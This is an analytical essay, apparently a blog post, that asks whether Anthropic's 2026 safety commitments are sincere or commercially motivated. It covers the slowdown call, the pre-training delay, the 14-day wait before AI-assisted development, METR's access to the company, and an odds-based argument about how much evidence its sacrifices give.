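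Anthropic's position on China is ambiguous in the same way. It supports limits on selling advanced chips to Chinese buyers, which Amodei says has caused trouble with partners on whom the company depends heavily. thezvi notes that OpenAI has stopped supporting these limits. Anthropic also refuses to sell its AI services to companies under Chinese control, even through other countries, and Amodei believes it is the only frontier lab to do so. Both policies have disadvantages for Anthropic, but they also hold back Chinese competitors, and a person can favour them for national security reasons without worrying about AI catastrophes.

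### The call to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that the industry "must slow the pace" of making models more capable. Sam Altman agreed the same day and promised to match Amodei's offer to admit evaluators, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". The statement does not separate sincere labs from others, because two of Anthropic's main rivals could endorse it within hours.

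Critics compared Anthropic's statements with its commitments. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observes that the only step Anthropic promised to take alone was to let others watch it. Slowing down depended on agreements with other companies, an exemption from American competition law and talks with authoritarian governments. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points to the tension between Anthropic's statements and its plans to sell shares. Calvin lists contrary acts, including deals for $500 billion of computing, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and the company's comment after the White House accord that "you can't do safety from second place".

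METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. This can't show that Amodei ignored his own advice, though it looks like the most damaging evidence. METR gathered its data between August and October, when progress came largely from decisions Anthropic had made before the essay. Amodei similarly replied that the computing deals were ordinary business and predated his call.

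His general defence is that a lab has more influence over its rivals when it leads them. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field, but he still thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Outsiders can't verify this claim, because it depends on a belief that only Anthropic's leaders could report.

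On 30 November Anthropic went further. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that the company had delayed pre-training its next model (the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data) from November to January. It had also delayed the full internal use of one frontier model. Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay. If that is true, the easiest explanation for the August and September pauses, that they were responses to incidents, does not apply to this delay. He called the six-week delay substantial because the leading American labs are often only a few months apart.

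How much Anthropic gave up depends on what it would otherwise have done in November. It lost nearly half of a three-month lead if the chips and training data were ready, but little if they weren't. It could also have used the chips for customers or for other kinds of training. Anthropic's shares rose by about 10% on the day of the announcement, so investors don't seem to have been alarmed, though other news may have moved the price. METR now has close to an employee's access and could look for plans from October that show the original start date.

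Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using a new advanced model to help build its successors. Amodei himself recommended 60 to 90 days. Suppose a lab finishes a new model every 70 days, each one doubles the speed of research over what people could do unaided, and work on the next model stops completely during the wait:

| Wait after each model | Time between models | Pace compared with unaided research |
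|---|---|---|
| None | 70 days | 2 times |
| 14 days | 84 days | 1.7 times |
| 60 days | 130 days | 1.1 times |
| 90 days | 160 days | 0.9 times |

In this example, the wait that Amodei recommends would roughly cancel the speed-up from AI, while the wait that Anthropic adopted would preserve most of the speed-up. In practice, both waits would slow work less than this, because staff can keep using the previous model in the meantime. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen its wait over time. A sincere lab that fears losing its lead could choose a shorter wait than he recommends, but so could a strategic lab that wants credit for a small sacrifice.

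### Eight sacrifices with one explanation

In his reply to Calvin, Amodei argued that Anthropic's costly acts over the past year far outweighed the acts on Calvin's list. His examples included the biology filters, the delayed general release of Mythos and the dispute with the Pentagon. He acknowledged that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each one. thezvi doesn't think any of them was a cynical scheme, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to act in several cases.

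Many weak signals can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. If a sincere lab were 1.3 times as likely as a strategic one to perform each of eight independent acts, all eight together would multiply the odds of sincerity by about eight, raising an observer's estimate from 50% to 89%. But a single commercial plan could explain most of Amodei's list. A company that sells itself as the careful choice attracts researchers and cautious business customers, and it has to keep making visible sacrifices to stay convincing. If that plan explains all eight acts, together they are little stronger evidence than one. Calvin's examples aren't independent either, since a belief that the lab must stay in front explains most of them.

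The Pentagon dispute is the hardest case to explain as a commercial plan, because it put much more business at risk than an ordinary sacrifice would. A sacrifice that a lab never advertised would be even harder to explain that way. If METR found records that a lab had cancelled a profitable training run over a safety worry and told nobody, the wish for a good reputation couldn't easily explain the decision.
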